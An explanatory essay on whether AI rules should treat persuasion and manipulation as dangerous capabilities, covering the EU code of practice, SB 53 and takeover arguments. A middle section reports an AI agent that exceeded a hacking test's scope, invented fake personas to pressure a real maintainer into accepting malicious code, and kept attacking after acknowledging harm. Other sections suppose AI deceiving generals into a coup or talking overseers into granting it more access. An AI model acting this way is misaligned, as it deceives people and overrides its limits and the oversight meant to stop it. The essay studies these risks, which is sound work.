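# Should AI regulation treat persuasion and manipulation as dangerous capabilities?

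## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and a dangerous capability

AI companies and lawmakers keep lists of abilities that could make a very capable AI model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They disagree about whether persuasion belongs on those lists. The European Union's code of practice for developers names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took persuasion off its list in 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, does not mention persuasion but covers some of it through a clause on conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

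Some of the disagreement comes from how broad the word "persuasion" is. It covers both a doctor who talks a patient into a vaccine and a swindler who talks a pensioner out of their savings, so a rule meant to stop the swindler could easily also restrict the doctor.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two other forms of influence. Coercion uses an incentive that almost nobody could refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion differs from both because the person can, at least in theory, resist it.

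They then divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. That last condition excludes ordinary politeness, which also uses a mental shortcut, since people agree more readily with those they like, but is unlikely to make anyone's decisions worse.

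Manipulation can bypass a person's reason by working outside their awareness, or counter it by stirring up a fear or desire that overrides their better judgement. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but plenty of manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for ending a conversation may not have said anything untrue.

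Philosophers often describe manipulation as intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues leave both conditions out of their working definition and consider only the likely effects of a model's output, which avoids the question of whether a language model intends anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason. However, the study measures manipulation by counting tactics in the model's text, without testing for intent.

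Other definitions of persuasion are much broader. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, includes capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing new ideologies. A broad definition is useful because a companion chatbot might change someone's politics over a year of friendly talk without sending a single message that a reviewer would flag. But most successful apps capture attention, and a regulator would struggle to set a limit on an ability defined so broadly.

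### One sales pitch in four versions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do with $20,000 in savings, and the company behind it has told it to steer people into a particular fund. Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which people divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one that could gain or lose 25% or more in a year.

The model could give the user both of those figures, explain that the savings account pays less but will not shrink, and argue that someone who can leave the money alone for ten years can afford the swings. This is rational persuasion, even though the model is pushing the user toward one choice. The user can check each claim and reject the advice.

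Now suppose the model mentions the 25% gain and leaves out the 25% loss. Every sentence is true. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can change how a choice is presented, and they consider such changes manipulative when, for example, they use biases to hide or distract from the most relevant information. By that standard the pitch is manipulation, because the chance of losing a quarter of the money is what a saver needs to know. Leaving out the fund manager's name would be harmless. But every argument leaves something out, so somebody has to judge which omissions matter.

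The fund experiment shows how easy it is to overlook one-sided selection. Instead of talking to a model, people in the comparison group read cards with three arguments for one fund and three against the other, so one-sided selection was part of the baseline. Such selection is also not among the eight manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted, which include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.

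Their list includes false urgency, which they define as pressing someone to decide by stressing a short timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. If the model falsely tells the user that the fund closes to new investors tonight, the pitch is plainly manipulative, but if the fund does close tonight, the deadline is a relevant fact. A tester with only the transcript could not tell the two cases apart.

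Finally, the model could claim that the fund has never had a losing year when it has had several. This is deception, the easiest version to classify for anyone who can look up the fund's record.

A threat to freeze the user's account unless they transfer the money would be coercion rather than persuasion, but even this distinction is not sharp. El-Sayed and colleagues count threats among their manipulative strategies, giving the example of a model that ends the conversation when a user does not comply. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because most real conversations contain some of each. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

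If a rule covers only manipulation, someone has to decide which pitches are manipulative. Covering all persuasion would avoid that decision, but it would also treat good financial advice as a hazard.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The savings example also illustrates two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to the person's reasoning, as when the user decides about the fund under a false deadline or with the key fact missing. Outcome harm occurs when the user or somebody else ends up worse off afterwards.

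Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. After the honest pitch, the fund might fall by a quarter just before the user needs the money for a house, which is a bad outcome even though nobody bypassed the user's reasoning. After the lie, the fund might rise by a quarter, leaving the user richer but still wronged. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong in itself, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues find no process harm in rational persuasion, though they don't count arguments as rational if they use jargon the listener can't follow. They find that both rational persuasion and manipulation can lead to outcome harm.

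They recommend that developers work on process harm, partly for practical reasons. Outcomes depend on who the user is. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger someone already underweight, and a developer cannot know in advance which of them will ask. Manipulative tactics leave traces in the text. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad.

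Process harm alone, however, is a weak basis for a rule about severe harm. Lying to a saver about a deadline wrongs only one person. To bring process harm under a law on catastrophes, someone has to show that small harms to many people add up, or that a few manipulated people in the right positions could do great damage. Akbulut and colleagues raise the first possibility, but their experiment could not test it because they studied one-on-one conversations between a person and a model and, for ethical reasons, could not cause anyone real harm.

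They do provide two measures that roughly match the two harms. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how far its persuasion changes what people believe or do. The two did not rise together in their tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy questions. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a side to argue. Yet the effect on people was nearly the same. Among participants who started out neutral or already leaning the model's way, 56% moved at least halfway towards the end of the scale when the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and 55% did when it was given only a side to argue, against 47% of those who only read cards.

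Efficacy in this sense includes cases where a good argument convinced someone. A high score therefore shows that a model is persuasive, but not whether it is manipulative.

### How persuasion came to be a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could lead to severe harm and that a rule therefore requires developers to test for and guard against. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early, detailed account of the idea. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and institutes. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order.

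Their list has nine entries, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control), and "persuasion and manipulation". A model has this last capability if it is effective at shaping beliefs, even towards false ones, promoting narratives, and convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. Deception is a separate entry, which covers skills such as predicting how a lie will affect a listener and keeping track of what to withhold.

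The persuasion entry considers only how effectively a model persuades, so a model that changed minds by excellent arguments alone would qualify. This makes the entry considerably broader than a rule about harmful manipulation. It also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Shevlane and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society at large, because tests of a model reveal little about them. But one of their own examples of extreme harm is a significant erosion of public discourse, and it is hard to see how that could happen except through such interactions.

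A dangerous capability is something a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable some actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. A model that never manipulates anyone on its own initiative may still write highly persuasive scripts for fraudsters.

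Persuasion was never as firmly established on lists of dangerous capabilities as weapons or hacking. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early forum post, describes the subject as important but leaves open whether it is a separate threat, an instance of the general difficulty of controlling AI, or one of the ways the world might change. Another post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends tests for hacking and biological weapons outright, but only "maybe" for manipulation or persuasion. In that category it covers rapport-building and deception, but not attempts to shift political opinions.

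### How a dangerous-capability rule works

Laws and company policies of this type follow much the same steps, so one template can draw on both. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws on the EU code, SB 53 and the common elements of company policies.

Lawmakers or the company first list the risks that count. They then set a capability threshold, the level of an ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describe the safeguards they would need at each level of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next level. A threshold for persuasion might be the ability to get savers to invest in a bad fund twice as often as a trained salesperson does.

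Then the developer tests the model. Shevlane and colleagues mention a game called Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. The European Commission's code calls for lighter tests at intervals during development and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards, which might mean pausing training, changing the training method, restricting who can use the model or deciding not to release it. The code then requires the developer to reassess the risk from the start. Finally, developers send the EU's AI Office an account of the risks and safeguards before release, according to the summary of commitments in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the code's drafters.

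The EU code requires developers to look for systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. If they conclude that a danger does not qualify, they need not analyse it further. They cannot rule out four risks this way. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Developers must write scenarios, run tests and reach a judgement for each of the four, even if their staff consider the danger remote. A taskforce of the companies that signed the code has already discussed manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

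A list of dangerous capabilities sets out what developers must investigate before anyone gets hurt. Listing a capability does not ban it. A developer may still release a model it finds highly persuasive if it judges the risk acceptable. Using a chatbot to commit fraud remains illegal even if persuasion is not listed.

### Explicit, implicit and no coverage

A rule covers persuasion explicitly when it names persuasion or manipulation as a risk to assess, as the EU code does. It covers persuasion implicitly when it doesn't name it but includes some of its harms under a broader clause, as SB 53 does. If a rule does neither, a developer may still test for persuasion but doesn't have to under that rule.

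If a regulation explicitly covers manipulation, the developer of the model selling the fund must assess before release whether the model can sway savers with false deadlines and half-truths. If the regulation covers only crimes, the question is whether a human salesperson would have broken the law with the same pitch. An outright lie is the most likely to qualify, and a selection of true facts is much less likely to. If the regulation covers neither, nobody has to make either assessment.

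OpenAI faces all three situations at once. It no longer lists persuasion in its own policy, and it has to comply with SB 53 in California. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists it as a signatory, and signing the code commits it to assessing harmful manipulation in Europe.

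## The case for treating persuasion as a dangerous capability

The drafters of the European code put harmful manipulation in the same group as biological weapons and cyber offence. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the fullest recent argument for taking it that seriously. Linch thinks that many people in AI safety see persuasion as just one more thing to keep track of, and would rank it among the most important. The argument has five steps:

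1. AI persuasion is already well within the human range.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover, meaning that AI systems take control away from people.
4. Even without a takeover, AI that persuades as well as the best humans, or better, could do catastrophic harm.
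5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch's broad definition of persuasion also covers attempts to change what people expect others to do. It excludes only unskilled force, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone, and unskilled payment. This breadth makes the five steps easier to accept, because a model has more ways to be dangerous. It also means the argument, if it works, supports a rule that covers more than manipulation.

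### How good AI could become

The claim about current ability is the least disputed of the five, at least for short conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Linch ranks today's models between experts and the very best humans at persuasion in experiments, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world.

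The lower estimate is a large concession to sceptics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests this is because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. That is a serious obstacle for a campaign trying to reach strangers, but much less of one for an assistant that its users already consult every day, and the worst scenarios mostly involve people who already rely on AI.

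Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being meaningfully better at persuasion than the best humans in several important respects. Linch's examples of the best are people like Bill Clinton talking politics in person and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A model could meet this standard without hypnotising anyone or winning every argument.

One reason to expect such models is that computers have rarely stopped at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has an exact score, and a program can play millions of games against itself. A developer who wants to train a model to win people's lasting loyalty has to wait months to find out whether it worked, or train it on simulated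 people who may not behave like real ones.

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) reaches the same conclusion without relying on a trend. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find something that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A market maker in finance profits similarly by buying shares from people who want to sell now and selling them later to people who want to buy. Both customers are better off, and the market maker keeps a cut. An AI that was extremely good at finding deals that benefit both sides could get people to do a great deal for it without deceiving anyone. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive AI could be, and thinks that even this limit would probably be superhuman for a sufficiently intelligent model.

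Binder's argument creates a problem for regulators because everything in it counts as rational persuasion, which a rule against manipulation would not cover. Yet a bargain that benefits both parties can still hurt everyone else. For example, a mayor might approve a badly secured data centre because it really would bring jobs to the town.

The main objection is that humans may already be close to the limit of persuasive ability. One version, which appears on the page of the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, is that persuasive people have probably had more children for a very long time, so evolution has had far more opportunity to improve human persuasion than human mathematics. On that view, superhuman mathematics and programming should arrive long before superhuman persuasion. There is also some historical support for the objection. Even the most celebrated politicians mostly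 rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, so some of their apparent talent may be luck.

*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that because evolution also shaped the people being persuaded, a short conversation with an untrusted stranger should rarely change anything important about how they act.

But evolution was limited to a single brain that could hold one conversation at a time. A model can answer in seconds with many relevant facts, and it can talk to a million people at once. It could also imitate many kinds of persuader. A preacher and a salesman succeed with different audiences, so a model that could imitate whichever suited the listener would be more persuasive overall than either, even without beating them at their own speciality. This last advantage is less certain, since Simon reports that tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics has made them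 little more persuasive in experiments.

*Risks from AI persuasion* also suggests that a model only as persuasive as a good friend could have large effects, even if no model ever surpassed the best humans. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do. Personal time is scarce, so no campaign can supply every voter with a close friend, but an AI company can come much closer to doing so.

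### A model that gets people to act for it

In the most dramatic scenarios, a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to Tadepalli, persuasion could matter early in such a scenario because a model that cannot yet do much by itself might talk people into doing things for it.

A model that can persuade people can act through them. Skill at hacking might get it into a computer, but many organisations require a person to approve a change, sign a contract or unlock a door. A model lacks the legal authority or physical means to do these things itself, but a person it has persuaded can do them. That person can also vouch for the model to colleagues who would never trust a machine that asked them directly.

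A small real example comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access left on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

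Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and UK AISI concludes that it did so as a by-product of trying to complete its task. The task was purely technical, but the model needed a person's approval and used social pressure to get it. Advocates of explicit coverage expect persuasion to appear in this way, as a means to some other end. Asking the model to argue about politics with volunteers would probably not have revealed the behaviour.

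The incident is evidence of propensity, but it is much weaker evidence that models are dangerously persuasive, because the pressure failed. Such behaviour was also uncommon, even under permissive conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and not all of those involved deceiving people. UK AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The model's actions were aimed at solving a puzzle rather than gaining power.

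It is also unclear whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the events in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. The model often said that its target was not a real person, and gave bad reasons. As the researchers added more information showing that the maintainer was real, the model increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. So a mistaken belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain what it did.

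A human reviewer stopped the code, which suggests that ordinary caution works. But UK AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and that such vigilance might fail against a more capable agent. A critic of regulating persuasion explicitly could also argue that the damage would have come from malicious code, which rules on cyber offence already address.

The invented supporters were a crude trick, and a more capable model might not need tricks. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have excellent reasons to trust a model that is usually right. The danger it describes is that they may not notice when something is off, rather than that the AI will act like a pushy salesman. If a company's AI adviser had been right about a hundred decisions in a row and then recommended giving itself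 more access to the company's servers, the directors would need a good reason to overrule it.

### Help with seizing political power

Persuasion could also help a human take power. In Kastner's fictional scenario, the head of an AI company does so through a gradual political rise. Kastner first planned a military coup, but reasoned that a superintelligent AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably find a less heavy-handed way. The chief executive is well placed to take credit for the AI's apparent benefits, some real and some illusory. Kastner imagined an AI with superhuman political skill, but tentatively suggests that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough when combined with extremely good information about what everyone involved wants and knows.

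Persuasion matters because political power depends on obedience. Weapons do not help a would-be ruler if soldiers refuse to use them. Linch gives the example of convincing a general that all the others support a coup, a claim that can become true if enough generals believe it.

Suppose a country has ten generals, each of whom will join a coup only if at least six others do. If they all expect the rest to stay loyal, nobody moves. Now an AI adviser privately convinces each of seven generals that the other six have already committed. This is false, but all seven then join because they believe it, which makes it true. None of them had to change their opinion of the government, so a test that measured shifts in political attitudes would have missed the effect.

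This deliberately simple example ignores that real generals talk to one another and that one of them might report the plot. Conspirators have also spread this sort of rumour for centuries without AI. But an AI could estimate each person's breaking point in detail and hold all the private conversations at once. It would also reduce the number of human accomplices who might talk.

### Fraud and recruitment at scale

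Scammers can already use AI to commit fraud. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026) describes a case in which scammers used live fake video to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff of the firm Arup. They convinced a finance employee to transfer $25.6 million in 15 payments. Because the employee was authorised to send the money, the scammers did not have to breach a bank's security.

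Fake video was probably more important than skilful talk in that case. Persuasion matters more in frauds that take weeks of patient conversation, such as romance scams. Until recently, a criminal needed at least one skilled person for every few victims. A model could hold thousands of these conversations at once, in the victims' own languages.

Even so, fraud could not easily cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Shevlane and colleagues set the threshold for extreme harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. Reaching even $100 billion would take about 4,000 frauds the size of Arup's. Criminals could conceivably manage that if they automated everything, but banks, police and victims would have many chances to notice.

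Recruitment could do severe harm with far fewer people. UK AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that extremist groups are using AI to recruit more people, and that state-linked actors have used it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. The institute adds that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

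Most other dangerous capabilities help people who already want to do harm. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon is useful only to someone who wants one. A persuasive model could make more people want to do harm, or win over one of the few who already have the necessary training or access. A regulator might therefore worry about such a model even if all dangerous instructions had been removed from it.

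### Lasting damage to a society's judgement

Linch's fourth step also includes harms that don't involve a coup or a crime. AI could lead many people to believe false things, leaving them less able to handle the arrival of superhuman AI. It could also entrench preferences that people would have given up after thinking more carefully, making the future worse in ways nobody would later want to correct.

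If AI damages people's ability to judge what is true, it will also weaken their response to the next emergency, including their decisions about how to regulate AI. A cyberattack on a power grid may be terrible, but everyone can still tell that the lights are out and argue about what to do next.

AI persuasion can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a model on ratings from users who enjoy agreement may end up with a model that flatters them. A model with a slight political slant may select facts that fit that slant in every conversation. Linch counts both as persuasion, even when there is no intent to mislead. jsteinhardt points to many reports of people, some with no history of mental illness, who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots.

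One objection is that people may learn to discount a charming chatbot, as they learned to ignore junk email. The maintainer who refused the suspicious code had evidently learned similar caution. But people adapt by noticing that something has fooled them, and flattery is pleasant enough that many users will never notice. People can also adapt too far. If they respond to misleading AI by distrusting everything they read, they will ignore accurate warnings too.

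Defenders also have the same tools as attackers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and that later corrections undid the damage. Critics who regard the harms of persuasion as reversible can cite that result. Instructing the models to use only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

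These findings are encouraging, but they depend on who controls the model. A developer can instruct a model to be accurate, but a propagandist running their own copy can leave that instruction out. A correction helps only if someone knows who was misled and can get them to listen. Costello and colleagues also found that people trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy than after it had argued against one. Attackers may have an advantage even when defenders have the same tools, particularly if no one uses those tools to respond.

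### Whether persuasion matters only in combination

The hardest objection is that persuasion alone might not lead to catastrophe. In the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one critic asks what catastrophic thing an AI would talk people into that human advisers would not have talked them into anyway. The critic also expects developers to stop models from saying whatever they want on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious. The critic thinks the real problem is how to build trustworthy advisers for a time when events move too fast for humans to follow, and that the word "persuasion" obscures this problem.

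Much of this is right. In nearly every scenario above, persuasion causes harm in combination with something else. The model in the AISI test needed to write code before it had anything to ask the maintainer for. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario already runs one of the world's most powerful companies. A highly persuasive model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it could not plan ahead and nobody was misusing it.

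However, the same is true of other capabilities on the usual lists. A model that copied itself to another computer and then did nothing would harm nobody, yet Shevlane and colleagues include self-proliferation because it makes other dangers much harder to contain. Persuasion can have a similar effect if a model uses it to get past the people who are supposed to stop it. Human oversight is one of the main safeguards against every other risk, and it depends on the overseers' ability to resist bad arguments.

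A rule that set a fixed capability threshold for persuasion would treat two equally persuasive models alike, even if one could only answer questions and the other could work unsupervised for days with access to email and a budget. To account for this difference, developers would need to assess persuasion together with a model's other abilities and the access they plan to give it.

### Whether persuasion comes first

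Linch concludes that people should do significantly more about persuasion, and naming it in law is one way to do so. The case for acting early depends partly on which abilities AI acquires first. Tadepalli cites a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. If he is right, persuasion could allow an otherwise limited model to gain control, and a rule that covered persuasion would remove one of the earliest dangers.

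In a note later added to the essay, Linch explains having written most of it before a METR report on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Linch still considers much of the analysis broadly correct, but now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards treating a pause on AI as a higher priority.

This weakens the argument about takeover more than the others. Once AI can do all the work of improving AI, models might quickly gain many dangerous abilities, including some that might let them take control without human help. A regulator with limited staff would then have reason to examine automated research first. Fraud, recruitment and political manipulation depend much less on which ability comes first, because a model no more persuasive than a skilled human could already make them cheaper.

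## Rules that name manipulation: the European code and Google DeepMind's framework

A developer who accepts Linch's argument still needs to know what to test for and what level of persuasiveness is too high. The European code of practice and Google DeepMind's safety policy both name manipulation as a danger and tie it to harm on a large scale or in high-stakes settings, but they let the company decide what level is too high.

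### How the code defines harmful manipulation

The European Commission's final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 describes this risk as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must occur "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

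Under the appendix, the risk also includes significantly strengthening any of these abilities, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people are unaware of the influence or could not reasonably detect it. It mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

Although the heading refers only to manipulation, the definition includes persuasion among the means. Whether it covers honest persuasion depends on the meaning of "distortion". The code's glossary defines deception, as behaviour by a model that systematically produces false beliefs in others, but it does not define distortion, persuasion or manipulation. If a model won over a million voters using only accurate facts and fair arguments, one lawyer could argue that it distorted nothing, and another that the drafters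 meant to cover campaigns on that scale. The code tells signatories to settle such doubts in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. That favours assessing a very persuasive model even if it never lies.

The phrase about large populations and high-stakes decision-makers is more useful because it covers both small harms to very many people and cases where a few powerful people are misled. The ten generals in the coup example would clearly count as high-stakes decision-makers. The maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent pressed to accept malicious code is a harder case, because he or she is a single software volunteer and may not count as one. The code's entry on loss of control, which mentions deception, fits that incident better.

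The word "strategic" also narrows the definition, because a chatbot that flatters its users as a by-product of training is not carrying out anyone's strategy. The code lists public mental health among its examples of possible risks, so the chatbot's developer would still have to consider it, but could decide that the risk is not systemic.

### What changed between the drafts

Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds. Their first draft, in November 2024, used the heading "persuasion and manipulation", which also covered large-scale disinformation and election interference. By the third draft, in March 2025, the heading had narrowed to harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory would have to assess. Large-scale discrimination, which the first draft had listed beside it, had become optional for companies to consider.

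That month, members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters were making it voluntary to address risks to democracy and fundamental rights. The AI Act supports their complaint, because its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

The final code partly meets the objection. When signatories list the risks their model might pose, they must draw on examples that include risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. But they decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic, so a threat to democracy is certain to get a full assessment mainly when it involves manipulation. If a model mistakenly gave voters the wrong polling dates, that would not be manipulation, and the developer would have more freedom to set the problem aside.

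The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also leaves out numerical targets (key performance indicators), and its introduction says not to expect any in the final version. Each company therefore has to set its own threshold for manipulation.

### What a signatory has to do

Suppose a political consultancy uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters, and this changes the votes of 3% of them. That is 60,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. A developer could use this as one of the scenarios that the code requires for manipulation, perhaps alongside one about a minister who relies on an AI adviser. The developer can choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as they are "appropriate".

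The developer then collects evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as past incidents, published research or interviews with vulnerable people. After that, it tests what the model can do, what it tends to do, what effects it has, or some combination of these. A company might therefore count manipulative tactics in transcripts without measuring whether they change any votes. However, the code also requires external validity, meaning the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company that only counted tactics would struggle to show this for the election scenario.

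Under the code, testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for testing most risks. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. If the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception may matter more for manipulation than for hacking, because a proper test of persuasion requires experiments with people as well as computer skills.

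Next, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A label such as "moderate" is enough. The code is much stricter about defining when the risk becomes unacceptable. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For most risks, a company that finds tiers unsuitable may use another test, but this exception does not cover the four listed risks. So a developer must find something to measure for persuasion, however hard that is, and leave a safety margin for its own mistakes.

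If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. In the election scenario, it could look for accounts that run thousands of political conversations at once. This would interfere less with legitimate use than making the model refuse to discuss politics, and the code encourages targeted measures that preserve useful abilities.

The company's report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which would let officials read some of the model's attempts at persuasion instead of relying on a score. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only if it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

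The duty continues after release. A signatory that learns its model was involved in someone's death has ten days to report it, or 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. These deadlines suit cases where a chatbot drives a user into a crisis. The code sets no separate deadline for a manipulated election, so the company would have to decide whether the manipulation had led to a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, which must also be reported within 15 days.

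### Who has signed and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Some of the 21 are small firms with no model powerful enough for the safety rules to apply, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes signing the safety chapter as optional for them. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

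Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risk under the AI Act, and must show by other means that it complies. It has not promised to treat manipulation as a systemic risk, however, and could argue that its model does not pose one. The Commission could disagree, but it would have to base its case on the Act's more general wording.

Until last summer, the Commission could not have done much about such a disagreement. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include requesting information, getting access to a model and having it recalled. Models already on the market get another year, until August 2027, according to *European Commission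 receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

The companies discussed manipulation scenarios at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE reports that the participants also considered how to forecast when models will reach riskier levels of capability, possibly by combining the companies' separate estimates into an industry-wide forecast. Agreement on scenarios would be valuable because without it, one company could test for election interference and another for investment fraud, and officials would be unable to compare the results.

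The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, moved on to other subjects, including how to learn about risks from the way people use a model after its release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This could help a great deal in detecting manipulation that builds up over months, which a short test would miss.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulative practices

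The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion does not have to be intentional. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

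Article 5 regulates a practice, while the code regulates the risk that comes with a model. If a chatbot falsely tells a pensioner that a fund closes tonight, and the pensioner loses most of their savings as a result, the company that runs the chatbot may have broken Article 5, even if nobody else was harmed and the model is small and cheap. That loss is far too small to be a systemic risk under the code. But a developer may have to assess a highly persuasive model under the code before anyone has used it to manipulate people.

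The ban is not enough, partly because it is hard to enforce against those who would do the most damage. A fine will not deter a foreign intelligence service that wants to swing an election. Regulators can more easily reach the company that built the model, which has an office, lawyers and a reason to cooperate, and which can act before the harm occurs. The ban's conditions are also difficult to prove, because somebody has to show that the system impaired a person's judgement and that the person would otherwise have decided differently.

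The ban's one clear advantage over the code is that it applies only to manipulative or deceptive techniques, so it plainly leaves honest persuasion alone. For the same reason, it would not cover an honest but harmful bargain like the mayor's data centre deal.

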